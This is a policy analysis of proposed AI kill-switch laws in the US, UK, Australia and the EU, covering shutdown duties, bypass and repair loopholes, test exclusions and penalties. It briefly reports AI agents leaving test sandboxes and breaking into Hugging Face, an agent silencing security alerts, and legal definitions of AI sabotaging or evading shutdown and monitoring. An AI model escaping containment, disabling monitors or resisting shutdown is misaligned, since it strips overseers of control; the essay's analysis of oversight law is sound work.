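Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US Congress as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Lieu wanted the federal government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The bill would apply to companies that offer AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from those systems. It would cover only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

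Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop inference (running a model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

The bill does not settle whether a company still "maintains" a shutdown capability if it switches off its only stopping element for a day. On a strict reading, the company lacks the capability that day and breaks the rule, though a looser reading would treat it as still having a mechanism that is under repair.

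The Secretary could add a test interval or a limit on bypasses to the rule, but neither is among the factors the bill requires the Secretary to consider. Those factors include graduated responses, such as slowing a system down or moving its work to a backup, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The Secretary must also publish standards for shutting down AI systems. These could cover tests and repairs, but they are voluntary and due three months after the first rule.

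Congress has good reason to leave such details to an agency, because shutdown equipment changes faster than legislation. OpenAI announced Control Room four months after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. The Secretary would have to renew the rule every year and could account for such changes then.

### Thirty days to correct a defect

A technical defect that puts a company in breach does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Without this clause, a company that found a fault while testing its mechanism would produce evidence against itself, so it might prefer not to test.

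But the 30 days run from when the company discovers the fault, not from when the fault starts. A fault could disable the mechanism for eleven months, and the company would still face no penalty if it made the repair in time. The clause protects even a company that never tests the mechanism and discovers the fault only when a real stop fails.

Thirty days is also long by the standard of Bridges's method for setting bypass limits, which would allow 30 days a year only for a safeguard that already fails on about one demand in 24. The clause determines when a company becomes liable, not how long its mechanism may be off, but a company under pressure could easily treat the 30 days as an allowance. Congress could tighten the clause by protecting a company only for faults it finds through scheduled tests, and by requiring it to restrict the AI system until the repair is complete.

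The clause probably does not protect a deliberate bypass, because a mechanism that someone switched off is not defective. A short bypass might still count as a "de minimis" (trivial) violation, which companies also have 30 days to correct.

### Incidents during tests and repairs

The bill defines four kinds of "covered incident":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down
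- unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- an AI system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which includes an AI system subverting such a mechanism

A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary can order a shutdown only after determining that a covered incident has occurred.

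All four exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Testers create situations in which a model might resist a shutdown, and without the exclusion, every test in which the model did resist would be a reportable incident.

The exclusion may also cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a cybersecurity test. The sponsors introduced the bill in response to that incident, but the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left their sandboxes, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", but the bill does not set that condition for "other structured testing". A narrower exclusion would cover only events that stay inside the test environment.

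The duty to maintain a shutdown capability has no exception for tests. A company would therefore have to be able to stop a model during testing, although the government might not have the power to order the company to stop it.

The reporting requirement has no exclusion for maintenance. A company might have to report a loss of control if an AI agent switches off a monitor during a repair without permission, much as an OpenAI agent silenced security alerts in October. But the company has nothing to report if an engineer switches off the same monitor to repair it and forgets to turn it back on, even though the monitor is off in both cases.

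Interference with a shutdown instruction is the only kind of incident that clearly concerns overrides. The wording is not limited to interference by AI, so an employee who cancels a valid stop command could cause a covered incident. Wrongly ruling that an alarm is false under OpenAI's 30-minute rule probably would not count, because nobody has yet given an instruction to shut down.

The bill is stricter about attempts to override the government's own orders. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails and the system stays stopped, as in a design that defaults to stop.

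### Penalties and inspections

A company that breaks the rules would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million for each day of the violation, or up to $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI systems, so even the lower penalty could exceed that income. For the largest developers, paying $2 million a day might cost less than interrupting their work.

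The Secretary is required to check a company's compliance only after the company confirms that it carried out an emergency order. The Secretary may investigate and demand documents earlier. The first emergency could therefore happen before anyone outside the company has seen the mechanism work.

Information that companies submit would be exempt from public disclosure. The exemption makes sense for details that could help an attacker, but it would also keep researchers from using the reports to estimate how often shutdown mechanisms fail.

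The bill was still at a very early stage in September, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Emergency exercises in the British amendment

The British proposal came closer to requiring proof that a shutdown would work. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system it runs, in a catastrophic emergency. His amendment, NC12, is titled *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. Eleven other MPs supported him, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

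If ministers took up the power, they would have to impose four requirements on data centre operators:

1. Operators must have the technical infrastructure to carry out a shutdown order.
2. They must have secure channels through which the government can send the order.
3. They must hold regular emergency exercises to ensure that an order "can be received safely and implemented".
4. After a shutdown, they must report the incident and take measures against a repetition before they resume work.

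Failure to comply would be a criminal offence. The exercises come close to a proof test because they cover the whole path from the minister's order to the stop. They would reveal an outdated telephone number or a dead power switch, and perhaps a forgotten bypass. But "regular" could mean weekly or every five years. The amendment does not specify whether operators must cut the power in an exercise or may just talk through the steps, and it has no rule on bypasses between exercises.

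NC12's emergency power applies only if the danger comes from an AI system available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. It would apparently not cover an unreleased model that escaped from a test, even though the equipment requirements cover data centres used for training.

The House of Commons had not considered NC12 by 3 June. NC12 evidently did not become part of the bill, because Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reported that he called it a "vital safety net".

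The government rejected the idea in September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, quoting a BBC report). This objection is strong when the dangerous system runs abroad, but weaker when an AI system in a British data centre is attacking British hospitals, because cutting its power would at least end that attack. Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group ControlAI supported NC12, gave malicious use of British data centres as one of his main reasons.

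On 19 October, the government instead tabled its own amendment on AI-related cyber incidents, leaving the details to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticises the amendment for giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. Inspectors could discover that a shutdown mechanism does not work, but neither article mentions a duty to have one.

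MPs have since debated the new clause. Miller, in *Cyber security*, objects that it lets the government gather information only after an incident and leaves companies to report near misses voluntarily, if at all. This matters for shutdown mechanisms because most forgotten bypasses are near misses. In October, the government promised to examine how companies could identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

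### Kill switches as a condition of sale

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, said his AI Emergency Button Act would require any company that wants to sell an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it.

Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. A News reported his concern that an open-ended mandate could reach AI throughout the economy, including search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. Kennedy conceded that his bill was imperfect but considered it necessary, according to The New York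 Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'*.

The House bill partly addresses Paul's concern, because its financial thresholds exclude most medical software and it mentions moving essential work to a backup system. But a hospital's software may depend on a large model that the bill covers, so shutting down that model could still affect patients.

Another weakness of a condition of sale is that it only ensures a switch exists when the product reaches the market. An engineer can still remove the switch later during routine maintenance, as in the invented case of the document-summarising tool. Kennedy's bill would need a continuing duty to prevent this.

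In Australia, the independent MP Andrew Gee introduced the AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill on 7 September. The bill would require certain advanced AI systems to have mechanisms for restricting, suspending and shutting them down, and would let the government intervene in serious cases. It would also halt construction of new AI data centres until Parliament had established safeguards and expressly lifted the ban. Existing centres could keep operating, so the pressure to get the safeguards right would fall on companies that want to expand. The House of Representatives had not scheduled further debate when the Cowra Guardian (2026) reported on the bill.

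### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

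Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. It is hard to argue that they can if a repair disables the stop button while the system is still making decisions. Article 14 therefore comes closer than the American bill to requiring a stop that remains available, although it sets no test interval and does not mention bypasses.

The Act would have done little about the incidents of July 2026. It classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, so a research agent is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. It also generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

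Article 14 does not apply yet either. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Italy has introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The Italian decree took effect on 30 September 2026, but it is unclear how much prosecutors can do with it before the EU's requirements apply.

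### Structure, performance or duty

Lawmakers who want a shutdown mechanism to stay available can prescribe its design, require a level of reliability, or impose a general duty and leave the method to the company. The clauses in the table are hypothetical.

| What the law prescribes | Possible clause | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | No software command may block the switch that cuts the servers' power | The wiring, and whether the switch works in every mode |
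| Performance | The mechanism must work on at least 99% of demands, counting time in bypass | Test results and bypass records |
| Duty | The company must maintain a capability to stop its AI systems | Whether the company's arrangements are adequate |

The best argument for prescribing structure is that an inspector can check it before anything goes wrong. The EU's machinery rules prescribe structure by requiring an emergency stop that works in every mode. Such a rule doesn't depend on statistics about how often an AI system would try to disable its own shutdown mechanism, which nobody knows. But if the law prescribes a particular circuit and the circuit has a flaw, every company's shutdown mechanism will have the same flaw. Reber's objection to permanent switches in chips would then apply to the whole industry.

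Requiring a performance level leaves companies free to choose their equipment and limits bypasses without a separate rule. A single-channel mechanism that spends 30 days a year in bypass is unavailable 8% of the time, so it cannot work for 99% of demands if they are spread evenly over the year. A company could meet the standard by shortening its repairs, adding a second channel or stopping the AI system while it works on the mechanism.

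Performance is hard to prove, however. To show with 95% confidence that a mechanism works at least 99% of the time, testers need about 300 stops without a failure. For 99.9%, they need about 3,000. A company can stop 3,000 harmless jobs, but it can't shut down a whole data centre that often. These tests also reveal little about deliberate interference by an agent.

Supporters of a general duty argue that companies' systems are too varied for a single prescribed switch. *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar article by a data officer at the software company ThoughtSpot, points out that most large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and services. It argues that they need to know which credentials and networks each agent can reach, and be able to cut off one system without disturbing the rest. It cites Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers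 of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks continuously but does not mention a stop button. A broad duty can also cover dangers that lawmakers did not foresee, and a company can't satisfy it just by completing a checklist.

A legal duty to maintain safeguards does not ensure that they work, as Knight Capital's trading losses illustrate. US rules already required stockbrokers to maintain reasonably designed risk controls and review them every year. The SEC found that Knight had broken these rules and fined it $12 million, but only after the losses. Similarly, a regulator that judges whether an AI shutdown mechanism is adequate only after an accident may be too late to prevent serious harm.

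Congress could combine these approaches by keeping the broad duty in the AI Kill Switch Act but defining "maintain" to mean that a company must be able to stop an AI system whenever that system is running. A company would then have to shut the system down before repairing its only stopping element, or have a second element ready. This would require the weak form of structural prevention without prescribing a particular technology. The Secretary would still have to require regular tests to reveal hidden faults.

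Companies would probably ask for an exception for systems that run in isolation during a test or repair. That would be reasonable if the isolation were reliable, but regulators would have to decide what evidence of isolation to accept. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both mistakenly believed that their test environments were adequately isolated.
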